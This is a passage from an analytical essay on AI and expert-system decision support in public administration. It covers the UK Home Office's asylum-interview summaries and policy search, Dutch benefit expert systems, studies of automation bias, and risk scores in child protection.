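| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

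The 23 minutes saved were 32% of transcript review time, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. With policy search, officials saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

Of the users who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The Home Office reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the same survey, it represents six people. One complaint was that the summaries had no references to the transcript, so a user who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

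Users were more confident in policy search. They reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately. But only 54% said they would continue to use it, and some saw no advantage over searching the notes themselves.

Reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the Home Office's quality-assurance system. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the piloted tools did not appear to improve or harm decisions. The reviewers linked none of the failures in the summary pilot to the tool being tested.

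That is weak evidence of no effect. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, a page of a European database on asylum systems, reports that only 52% of the ministry's decisions in 2024 met its own standards in internal checks. If about half the decisions in both groups would have passed, and reviewers had checked every logged case in the summary pilot, chance alone could still have produced a difference of up to about 11 percentage points between the groups. The reviewers checked only a sample, whose size the Home Office does not give, so they could easily have missed a moderate change in quality.

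The Home Office acknowledges other weaknesses in the comparison. It chose units that were available, which may not represent the rest, and officials reported their own times. For the most common nationality, outcomes did not differ significantly between users and non-users of the summaries, but the numbers were too small to test for effects on every group of claimants.

### Removed summaries and reported influence

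Technical specialists checked each summary against the transcript before any official saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. This was a sensible protection for the claimants, but because officials saw only summaries that had passed the check, the pilot could not show whether they would notice a faulty one. The quality comparison has the same limit, since it measured decisions made with vetted summaries.

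The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing users. None of those in the summary pilot felt that the summary had influenced their decision, and they thought it could not, because it replaced no stage of the process. People can report whether they copied a conclusion, but are less able to say which passages they would have noticed without a summary. A better test would give two groups of officials the same transcript with different summaries, one omitting an important explanation, and compare their findings.

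The time saved suggests that the summaries changed how officials read. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, although ministers maintain that officials still read every document. He concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that officials read it instead of the record.

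The Home Office did not measure how much of each transcript officials read with and without a summary, so the pilot does not show whether they read the same material faster or read less of it. People can read a long document faster when they know its outline. Some officials also used the summary as a refresher on a case they were returning to, which could have spared them a second full reading.

### How a summary can affect credibility

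An asylum claim often depends on whether the adjudicator believes the applicant's account. A practice guide by Pickup and Nollet for people challenging refusals lists the common grounds for disbelief, including discrepancies arising from the interview, implausibility, lack of corroboration and the timing of the person's flight. An automated summary can affect how the adjudicator assesses each of these through what it includes and where it places that information.

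An automated summary of an interview can mislead an official even if every sentence in it is accurate and it recommends nothing. Suppose a claimant from Iran says early in her interview that police raided her shop in March, and forty questions later says that it happened in the last month of the year. She explains elsewhere that she counts by the Iranian calendar, whose last month runs from about 20 February to 20 March, so the two answers agree. If the summary includes both answers but omits the explanation, an official who reads it first will probably take the second answer to mean December and think she contradicted herself.

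Checking the transcript may not correct the impression. The official looks up the two answers, finds both, and records a discrepancy. To discover the mistake, the official would have to read the passage about the calendar and connect it with the dates. Someone who reads the transcript from the start without a summary could also miss the connection, but would not begin with a contradiction in mind.

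The error can also favour the claimant. A summary that merges two conflicting accounts of an arrest into one story hides an inconsistency that the official should have explored. Summaries also drop incidental detail, which can make a specific and convincing account look vague. By this stage the interview is over, so an official who wants an explanation must go back to the claimant.

Johari (2026) attributes the problem to how generative models work. A retrieval tool shows existing passages to the official, whereas a generative model produces new text and compresses testimony whose meaning may depend on its cultural setting. The distinction is useful, but retrieval can also mislead, because a search that returned only the two dates would create the same false discrepancy. Retrieval does preserve the claimant's wording and its place in the transcript, which makes the surrounding answers easier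 to find.

Another objection is that officials who receive a finished summary miss the benefit of writing it themselves. The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group argues in *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* that officials write summaries partly to order their own thinking and become confident in a decision. But a tired official can leave out the calendar as easily as a model can, and the pilots did not compare officials' summaries with the tool's.

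Policy search can also influence how officials assess credibility, because they judge an account partly by what they know of the country. If the tool's answer omits a recent wave of arrests, a claim about such an arrest may seem implausible. The Home Office requires officials to open the full policy document before relying on it, which should reduce this risk if they read beyond the passage the tool summarised.

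### After the rollout

The Home Office gave policy search to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool to all caseworkers from April 2026. Specialists no longer check every summary first, so a faulty one can reach the person deciding the claim, a situation the pilot excluded.

Most public information about this period comes from a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, published in October 2026 as *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, but its evidence is mostly the Home Office's own replies to members of parliament and to freedom of information requests. The report identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

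The main figures come from a sample of 203 summaries that Home Office specialists checked between April and July 2026. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first assessment, citing the group's full report. Specialists examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 failed. Illingworth, citing the ministry's replies, gives the first-stage counts as 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. The group reports failure rates of 22% for the first stage and 15% for the second, both as shares of the whole sample.

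Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the specialists applied different tests. In the pilot they removed summaries that were inaccurate or lacked information. After the rollout, according to Illingworth, a summary failed if it was not useful for getting oriented in the case or if it scored two or below for factual consistency. Specialists also scored relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score could not make a summary fail. The summary in the Iranian example might therefore pass. Because the tests differed, the higher rates do not show that the tool became less accurate, but a first-stage failure rate of 22% is still high for a document that officials use to get oriented in a case.

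The sample was also small. Open Rights Group puts it at 0.3% of the summaries from those months. That percentage is based on about 70,000 cases, estimated from an average monthly caseload, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The Home Office has also not explained how the specialists chose the 203 summaries, but if they chose them at random, the true first-stage failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%.

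Other safeguards address the summaries only indirectly. In an April 2026 ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, and that its quality checks assess whether they considered every document. An official could pass that check after starting from a misleading summary. Officials can also report bad summaries to an inbox, which Illingworth says received seven reports in four months. Given 45 failures in a sample of 203, so few reports suggest that officials either miss most faults or do not bother to report them.

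According to the same ministerial answer, specialist testing of the policy search tool was continuing. EIN reports that by August a minister had confirmed that the testing had ended. Open Rights Group found no continuing quality control for the tool's answers.

The claimant would be most likely to notice that the calendar was missing. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI or show them the summary. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned from barristers, argues that denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries may breach data protection law. Showing claimants the summary before the decision would also give the Home Office a check on omissions that its own form does not provide.

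The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office, may examine the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year. The inspectorate would not confirm any topic in advance, but said it knew of the concerns and referred to an earlier finding that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

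The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It added that nobody can use the tools in isolation, that it monitors their performance, and that it will publish updated evaluations. This answers the charge that software decides asylum claims, but a summary can affect a credibility finding even if a trained caseworker makes every decision.

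The updated evaluations could address that if they gave officials unvetted summaries and recorded which faults the officials caught. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If that includes the version these tools use, the Home Office will have to change models and test the summaries again.

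## Steps the system supports only in part

The Home Office's tools help officials read and search but leave them to judge credibility themselves. In the 1990s, Dutch benefit offices similarly used expert systems that took officials through some steps of a decision and left the rest to them. *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (Groothuis, 2006) reports two studies that Marga Groothuis, a legal researcher at Leiden University, carried out between 1999 and 2002 on decisions made with such systems. As far as she knew, nobody had previously investigated how expert systems performed in daily government work on a complex legal task.

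For each study, Groothuis drew up a checklist of legal requirements from the benefit statute and general administrative law. She took a random sample of decisions, read the file behind each one and checked whether the decision met every requirement. She classified each error as one of content, wording or procedure. She also recorded whether the system gave full, incomplete or no support for the task in which the error occurred.

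### Housing assistance

The Dutch Ministry of Planning had used a system called IHS since the late 1980s to decide claims for housing assistance. IHS processed 75% of applications without human involvement. For the other 25%, an official entered data in response to questions, and the system showed an intermediate conclusion after each answer. IHS composed, printed and put in an envelope every decision letter, and nobody read the letters before they went out. Most of this study therefore concerns full automation, but it is a useful contrast with the other study.

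The ministry made 1,031,000 decisions on first applications between July 1997 and July 1998. Groothuis examined 200 of them and found 21 errors.

| IHS support for the task | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Incomplete | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 16 | 5 | 21 |

None of the 200 decisions had an error in its content. Groothuis attributes this to the rules for calculating the benefit, which were complicated but closed. A clerk working through a long calculation can skip a line or forget an exception, whereas a program performs the same calculation every time.

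Groothuis goes further and writes that IHS never made a mistake in applying the rules, but a sample of 200 files is too small to establish that. Even with no errors in the sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or some 15,000 wrong decisions that year. The sample would almost certainly have revealed a common misreading of the Act, but it might have missed one that affected only an unusual kind of household.

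All 16 wording errors breached the duty to give reasons. IHS built its letters from standard blocks of text, and a few blocks left out steps in the reasoning. If the sample was representative, about 82,000 letters that year had the same fault.

In three cases IHS failed to check data that the law required the ministry to verify. The remaining two errors were officials' typing mistakes, which did not change the amount awarded. Unchecked data can matter even when the rules are closed, because a correct calculation gives the wrong benefit if the income figure is wrong. *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* (Timmer and Rietveld, 2019) describes research by Marlies van Eck on Dutch agencies that base decisions on each other's data. Several agencies may treat a mistaken entry as true until someone corrects it.

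Nearly all the errors occurred under full support. Because IHS did almost all the work, there was little opportunity for errors elsewhere, so this does not mean that full support made errors more likely.

### General assistance

Dutch municipalities administer general assistance, a benefit for people without enough income to live on. About a fifth of the municipalities used MR-ABW, an expert system that a Dutch software company had developed in the 1990s. Its database held the General Assistance Act, local regulations, case law and the rules of general administrative law. The official entered facts such as the applicant's date of birth and income, and the program displayed an intermediate conclusion after each answer. It then drafted an advisory report and a decision and sent both to a word processor, where the official could edit them or print them unchanged.

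Groothuis examined 30 of the 1,145 decisions that one municipality made on first applications in 1999. She found 25 errors. The manager of the municipality's social security department went through the errors with her and agreed with her findings. *Expert system support and juridical quality* (Groothuis and Svensson, 2000) is an earlier version of the study.

| MR-ABW support for the task | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
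|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |

The one error under full support involved a rule that let the municipality disregard part of the earnings of parents with children under five, which made their benefit higher. One parent qualified for this allowance but did not get it. Groothuis found no fault in the program and thinks the official probably answered one of its questions incorrectly.

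Eleven of the errors under incomplete support were in the wording. MR-ABW's draft gave only some of the reasons or left important steps out of a calculation, and the official did not correct it. Faulty text also reached claimants in the housing study, but that happened because nobody read the letters. Here an official had the draft open in a word processor and could have changed it. The files do not show how many other drafts officials corrected, since a corrected draft would not count as an error.

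Where MR-ABW gave no support at all, officials had to rely on their own knowledge. They made eight errors, five of them in procedure.

### Sanctions without the circumstances

The other five errors under incomplete support, which account for most of the content errors in the study, were all of one type. A municipality could sanction someone who was applying for or receiving general assistance, but the official first had to take into account the circumstances listed in Article 14(2) of the Act. MR-ABW could draft the text that imposed the sanction, but it did not help the official weigh those circumstances. In all five cases, the officials left out the weighing.

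Suppose that a woman returned a form late because she was in hospital. The official would enter the facts that MR-ABW required, and the program would draft a sanction. The official then had to consider whether her illness made a difference, but there was no prompt on the screen to do so, and the official could print the draft without considering it.

The official never made a judgement that the Act required, which is a different error from following a wrong recommendation. The sanction might have been justified even if the official had considered everything, and Groothuis does not say whether making the judgement would have changed any of the five sanctions.

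The finding also depends on what officials wrote down. An official might have considered the circumstances and recorded nothing, although the manager's agreement makes it unlikely that this explains all five cases.

### Over-reliance and its rivals

Groothuis concludes that users may rely too much on an expert system and fail to use their own knowledge when they need it. This could happen if officials come to treat the steps on the screen as the whole task. A program that asks a series of questions, gives a conclusion after each and ends with a finished letter looks complete. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga's *Persuasiveness of expert systems* provides some support for this. The 84 people in its experiment thought a problem was easier when they believed the advice came from an expert system and saw it set out as rules.

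The explanation is plausible, but Groothuis's figures cannot confirm it because she had no comparison group of officials who decided similar claims without MR-ABW. Officials may already have been neglecting article 14(2) before they used the system. Weighing someone's circumstances takes time and judgement, and officials under pressure might skip it whatever software they used.

Designers leave the open rules to the official, and people find open rules harder to apply than closed ones. Officials would therefore make more errors on tasks that are not fully supported than on those that are, even if the software did not change how they behaved.

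The error counts do not show whether partial support is worse than none. Officials made 16 errors in tasks with incomplete support and eight in tasks with none, but Groothuis does not give the number of tasks of each kind. If each of the 30 decisions involved four partly supported tasks and one unsupported task, the error rates would be 13% for partly supported tasks (16 out of 120) and 27% for unsupported ones (8 out of 30). If each decision involved one partly supported task and four unsupported ones, the rates would be 53% and 7%.

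The sample is also small. Five sanction errors in 30 decisions is 17%, but the true share in that municipality could have been between about 6% and 35%. Groothuis does not say how many of the 30 decisions involved a sanction, so officials may have neglected the circumstances every time or only in some cases. She also does not say how many officials were involved. If one person handled all five cases, the errors might reflect that person's habits.

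The study does establish, more narrowly, that officials repeatedly did not add a missing step even when they were free to add it and the law required them to. An agency therefore cannot assume that its staff will fill the gaps a program leaves.

### The program as a checklist

Some developers expected the reverse. Like Frémont, they thought a program would stop officials from overlooking things. Van Noortwijk, Piepers and van der Wees, in *Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (1991), describe a Dutch social service that was testing a program two of its employees had written with JURICAS, software from Erasmus University in Rotterdam. As many as 90% of cases were routine, so an official could easily miss the single fact that made one case different. The program would act as a checklist, so that officials did not forget to ask for a fact while the client was still in the office, and it would leave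 them more time for unusual cases.

These were expectations, since the users were still trying the program alongside their normal procedure, but they are compatible with Groothuis's explanation. A checklist can make people more likely to do what is on it and less likely to do what is not. The first effect fits Groothuis's finding of only one error under full support, and the second fits what happened with the sanctions.

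Van Noortwijk and colleagues insisted that users needed a certain level of knowledge to use the program properly. That requirement fits poorly with their description of the finished process, in which a decision-maker checks a printed report, signs it and moves on to the next case.

### Tessec and its successors

Earlier research on general assistance had produced more favourable results. According to Svensson (*Information Polity*, 2002), several studies showed that Tessec, an expert system developed in the 1980s for the same Act, could improve officials' decisions. Groothuis notes that the earlier experiments with legal expert systems took place in laboratory settings.

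The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. A laboratory experiment can compare decisions made with and without a system, which was not possible with Groothuis's files. But its participants have no other claimants waiting, and they know that someone will examine their answers. Tessec could have improved decisions under those conditions even if officials using a similar program in a busy office skipped the steps it did not cover. A program can also improve decisions overall while increasing one kind of omission, if it prevents enough other errors.

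Despite the favourable studies, Dutch municipalities did not adopt Tessec, and its development stopped. Yet they widely used the MR systems, including MR-ABW, which were very similar and performed the same tasks. Svensson attributes this difference to a shift in attitudes towards the role of legislation in the meantime. Svensson's chapter *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making* (2002) names more specific factors: the role of national regulation, the professional status of the officials, and closer scrutiny of their offices. An office that expects inspectors to check its compliance with the rules has good reason to buy a program that applies those rules step by step.

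If Svensson is right, the sanction errors have another possible cause. Offices that had come to see their work as the correct application of rules might have paid less attention to individual circumstances even without the software. A Swedish researcher interviewed by AlgorithmWatch described a similar change in Sweden, where decisions about financial aid had moved from individual assessment towards general rules over some 20 years. She thought that turning the law into software changed the aid itself. The effects of the software and of an office's existing approach are hard to separate, because the offices most inclined to apply rules uniformly may also be the most likely to adopt a system that does so.

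### Errors that arise between user and program

A decision can be incorrect even when the software has no defect. In *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, De Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002) set aside flaws in a program's knowledge and reasoning and identified from the literature five other possible causes of incorrect decisions, all in the interaction between program and user. They then used these causes to look for risks in a small case study of a Dutch municipality that processed income support claims with a legal knowledge-based system.

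This distinction helps classify the errors Groothuis describes. The incomplete letters in the housing study came from the program alone, since no official worked on the text. The parent's missing allowance probably came from the interaction, because the program applied its rules correctly to a wrong answer. The sanction errors are harder to assign. MR-ABW did not misapply article 14(2), and a test of its rules would have found nothing wrong. The official had the authority, and perhaps the knowledge, to weigh the circumstances. The decision went wrong because the program produced a finished text when the official still had work to do.

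An agency that tests only the program will therefore miss this kind of error. It has to examine completed files, as Groothuis did, or watch officials at work.

Groothuis recommends that agencies analyse complaints and court cases, adjust the system or its instructions where necessary, and train users to recognise the danger of relying on it too much. However, complaints are a poor way to detect omitted steps. A claimant who receives a sanction letter with incomplete reasons may not know that the official had to consider her circumstances, so she may not complain about the omission. Training would help officials who do not know which steps the program leaves to them, but it would help less with those who know but are short of time. If the program prompted officials for the claimant's circumstances before drafting the sanction, every official would at least see the question.

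### Evidence since Groothuis

Dutch offices still use such systems. The national Algorithm Register, in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, lists a decision-tree program that helps staff in about 80 municipalities assess benefit applications and produce the documents. The Algorithm Register's *Social Domain* (2025) calls the risks small because employees can always depart from the system's suggestions. MR-ABW's users had the same freedom, yet in Groothuis's sample they left 11 inadequate drafts uncorrected and omitted the circumstances from five sanctions. This freedom is a weak safeguard against omissions, because officials have to notice that something is missing before they can add it.

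Users do not always defer to such programs. Timmer and Rietveld interviewed 15 people with experience of rule-based systems in Dutch legal practice, who said that legal professionals were reluctant to use one unless it saved them time. Many worked around it, for instance by still drafting contracts in a word processor. These users were lawyers in legal departments, who had more training than most benefit officials and more confidence in their own methods. Over-reliance may therefore depend on the user's expertise, which would fit Svensson's point about professional status.

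No later study appears to have tested directly whether partial support makes adjudicators omit the unsupported steps. Timmer and Rietveld found a "remarkable dearth of research" on rule-based systems in Dutch public administration, given how long agencies had depended on them. In Sweden, according to the description of Stockholm University's project *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*, no research had examined how automated decision support might influence individual assessments. The project studies changes in approval rates and benefit levels in five municipalities, and the grounds on which social workers reconsider a suggested decision. Those measures could reveal a change in outcomes, but not an omitted step that left the outcome the same.

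An agency can list the steps that an expert system covers, and staff can learn which ones remain theirs. But a generative tool such as a language model might discuss a claimant's circumstances in one draft and leave them out of the next, so an official would have to check every draft for the omission.

An experiment could separate the competing explanations by giving officials the same sanction cases under three conditions: without software, with a program that drafts the sanction, and with a program that asks about the circumstances before drafting it. If officials without software neglected the circumstances just as often as those who received a draft, the cause would lie in the task or the office. If officials neglected the circumstances mainly when they received a finished draft, the result would support Groothuis's explanation, which her 30 files could not do.

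## When adjudicators follow a recommendation

The officials in Groothuis's study omitted a step that their program did not cover. A system that recommends an outcome to the adjudicator creates a different risk. Nevada state senator Skip Daly expects appeals referees to become comfortable accepting what their new tool recommends. The referees' acceptance rate would not show whether he is right, because careful referees would also accept most recommendations from a good tool.

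### Accepting and rejecting advice

Suppose a tool recommends refusing the Colorado pay-cut claim because the whole workshop took the same cut, but payroll records in the file show that only this worker's pay fell. A deputy who refuses the claim anyway shows automation bias, which means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The deputy may have read the records and discounted them, or trusted the tool and never opened them.

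Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. A deputy who thinks young people quit on a whim might accept the recommended refusal at once if the claimant is 22, but check the payroll if the claimant is 50. A reviewer could detect this only by comparing how the deputy handled similar claims.

Deputies can also reject useful advice because they distrust software, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. If the payroll records confirmed that everyone took the cut, a deputy who ignored the tool's point about colleagues could make a worse decision than one who considered it.

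Justified reliance means following advice for a good reason. The deputy may have checked the payroll, or may know that the tool is reliable on this kind of question and have found nothing in the file that contradicts the advice. The decision can still be wrong, for instance if the employer falsified the payroll.

An agency cannot tell automation bias from justified reliance by counting how often adjudicators accept recommendations. An adjudicator who accepts 95% of them might be checking each one and finding the tool very accurate, or might be approving them without review. A low acceptance rate doesn't prove independent judgment either, because an adjudicator can override recommendations often and for bad reasons.

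### When review improves accuracy

An agency would need to know how often the tool's advice is right, how often adjudicators keep right advice, and how often they correct wrong advice. Suppose the decision is yes or no, such as whether a claimant is entitled to benefits, and each claim has a right answer. The tool's advice is right 90% of the time, and the adjudicator keeps 95% of the right advice and corrects 30% of the wrong advice. In 1,000 claims, the adjudicator would keep 855 of the 900 right recommendations and correct 30 of the 100 wrong ones, making 885 right decisions in total.

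| | Adjudicator follows | Adjudicator overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Advice is wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The final decision is right in the 855 claims where the adjudicator follows correct advice and the 30 where the adjudicator corrects wrong advice. Joint accuracy is therefore 85.5% + 3% = 88.5%. This is lower than the 90% the tool would achieve alone, because the adjudicator rejects correct advice in 45 claims, more than the 30 they put right.

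More generally, let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *k* the share of right advice that the adjudicator keeps, and *c* the share of wrong advice that the adjudicator corrects. Joint accuracy is *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*. Review helps if this is greater than *a*, and subtracting *ak* from both sides gives the condition:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *a*(1 − *k*)

The left side is the share of all claims in which the adjudicator corrects a wrong recommendation, and the right side is the share in which the adjudicator overrides a correct one. For a yes-or-no decision, review therefore improves on the tool only if more than half of the overrides are correct. In the example, 30 of the 75 overrides (40%) are correct.

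The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for an adjudicator who sometimes rejects correct advice to improve on it. An adjudicator who rejects 5% of correct advice and corrects 30% of errors would raise the accuracy of a tool that is right 70% of the time to 75.5%, but would not improve on a tool that is right more than about 86% of the time. With the same rejection rate, an adjudicator would have to correct more than 45% of errors to improve on a tool that is right 90% of the time, and more than 95% of errors if the tool were right 95% of the time.

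The adjudicator in the example agrees with the tool in 92.5% of claims. At that agreement rate, joint accuracy would be 97.5% if all 75 overrides were correct and 82.5% if all were mistaken. An agency could have experts re-decide a random sample of the overrides to learn whether review was helping. To estimate how many errors the adjudicators had let through, the experts would also need to re-decide a sample of the accepted recommendations.

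There may be good reasons to keep a human adjudicator even when the tool alone would be more accurate. If adjudicators got only 80% of claims right without the tool, then 88.5% with it would be a clear improvement, and this is the relevant comparison where the law requires a human decision. Some errors may also be more serious than others. If the 30 errors that adjudicators corrected were wrongful refusals and the 45 they introduced were wrongful awards, a legislature might prefer the less accurate arrangement. And when a rule is open enough that a careful deputy could decide either way, as in the version of the pay-cut claim where the whole workshop took the cut, there may be no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy.

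### Three experiments with a teacher's contract

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants acted as board members of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores and told the others that consultants had.

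The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to rely on the score or the evaluation. If people are especially inclined to follow automated advice, more of them should dismiss the low-scoring teacher when the score comes from an algorithm.

In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied the low-scoring teacher's name. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. This comparison included only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

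| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Followed the low score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the low score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed the low score, Dutch surname | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed the low score, Moroccan surname | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

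Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants. In the first two studies combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants, although the results are compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. In all three studies, a large majority instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

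The evidence of selective adherence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Citizens in the second study were more likely to follow a low score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, but the difference is statistically significant only in the researchers' preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.042), not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the difference comes from participants who believed that consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share following the score rose from 6.2% to 12.9% with the Moroccan surname, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% among those who saw an algorithm's score. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so the study does not show that algorithms reduce the bias, nor does it support the researchers' hypothesis that algorithms make it worse.

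### The childcare benefits scandal

In the third study, by contrast, civil servants were less likely to follow a low score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to flag high-risk applicants, and employees then checked the flagged requests manually. The authority wrongly accused families of fraud, many of them of foreign descent, and made some repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in mid-January 2021, shortly before the survey began on 2 February.

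The timing makes the explanation credible, and a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is consistent with knowledge of the scandal causing the distrust, although people who follow such news may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

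The reason the civil servants favoured the Moroccan-Dutch teacher is less clear. They may have become more alert to discrimination, or they may have wanted to look fair in a survey run by a government-owned research programme. The researchers consider both possibilities and prefer the first. They doubt that professional training explains the result, since other studies have found discrimination among highly educated officials. No civil servants took the survey before the scandal, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

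The scandal shows that human review can fail to correct bias in an automated system. Officials did look at the flagged files, but according to a press report that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc quote, the Dutch data protection authority found both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations discriminatory. The scandal does not show whether the flags made the officials more biased than they would otherwise have been.

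### What a vignette can detect

A vignette is a short hypothetical case that participants decide in a survey. Researchers can change one detail, such as a surname, and keep everything else the same, which they can never do with real files. A vignette also lacks many of the conditions under which automation bias is likely to develop.

In the teacher experiments, the contrary evidence appeared beside the score in a small table. An adjudicator usually has to find it, perhaps on page 40 of an interview transcript. Earlier research on pilots and clinicians described automation bias partly as a failure to search for such evidence. Participants could not fail in this way because the table had only two entries per teacher. They also made only one decision and never saw how the tool performed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems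 that are usually right.

The experiments also test only whether people trust an algorithm more than they trust human experts, which is narrower than the usual definition of automation bias in this field. A person who defers too much to both would not count as biased. Nor was any of the advice wrong in the strict sense. The researchers told every participant that the score had proved 95% accurate, so those who followed it against one written evaluation might have had good reason to, and the large majority who overrode it might have been rejecting useful advice.

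The task only partly resembles adjudication. Board members weigh evidence about a person and make a decision that matters to that person, but they choose the weakest of three people and apply no legal test. A benefit adjudicator has to decide whether each claimant meets the legal conditions, regardless of how many others do.

In an experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, people rated expert systems as more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same argument. That difference did not appear in the Dutch participants' choices. The two findings are compatible, because someone can admire a computer's objectivity and still believe a written evaluation that contradicts the computer. The expert-system advice also came with an argument, whereas the Dutch participants saw only a number. A generative tool that recommends an outcome with fluent reasons is closer to the expert system,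 so results from bare scores may understate how persuasive such a tool is.

### What social workers told an interviewer

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three decision tools, one in the United States and two in the UK. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it. Two people showed more than one of these patterns, so the counts add up to 15. At two of the four sites, practitioners were not yet using the tool in their daily work, so they were predicting how they would respond to it.

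Adjudicators who combined the two sources often used the tool as a prompt to look at a case again. One said a high score on a case she had meant to close would send her back to the file, though it might not change her mind. In terms of the arithmetic, this is how a reviewer should work, because the disagreement leads to a check, which decides the outcome.

Judgement also introduced bias. Snow described a boy whom the tool rated as low risk apart from poor school attendance, and said practitioners had wrongly closed an almost identical case the week before. Several people said they would now treat the boy with more caution. Snow classes this as recall bias, but accepts that some of them may have been learning sensibly from the earlier case. Seven of the nine who combined the tool with their own judgement showed some bias of this kind.

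Some of those who ignored the tool did not understand it. One said she had "no clue" how it produced a score. Others had seen it fail. One had visited a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. Distrust after an experience like that is understandable, but it is harmful if it extends to correct advice.

The one person who deferred had denied early in the interview that flags would guide her decision. Snow then gave her a case with five flags, in which her own earlier contact with the child had raised no concern, and she said she would investigate immediately. Snow suggests that she may have been avoiding risk more than trusting the tool. Either way, her general description of her practice did not predict what she would do. The Home Office relied on the same kind of self-description when it asked asylum officials whether summaries had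 influenced them.

Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common each pattern is. The practitioners' work also differs from adjudication. They can call the school, visit the home and revise their view later, whereas a deputy has to issue a determination that stands unless someone appeals.

### Risk scores in child protection

Two recent randomised trials in child protection involved officials deciding real cases. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied social workers in a large Colorado county who decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They worked in teams of about five and investigated roughly 30% of the reports. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based on the family's recorded history but not the new allegation,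 and it came with no recommendation.

The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it. Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records, which the teams did not control. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations among children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though the evidence for that drop is weaker (p = 0.068).

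The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated no more families than before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. An agency that tracked only how often decisions agreed with the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

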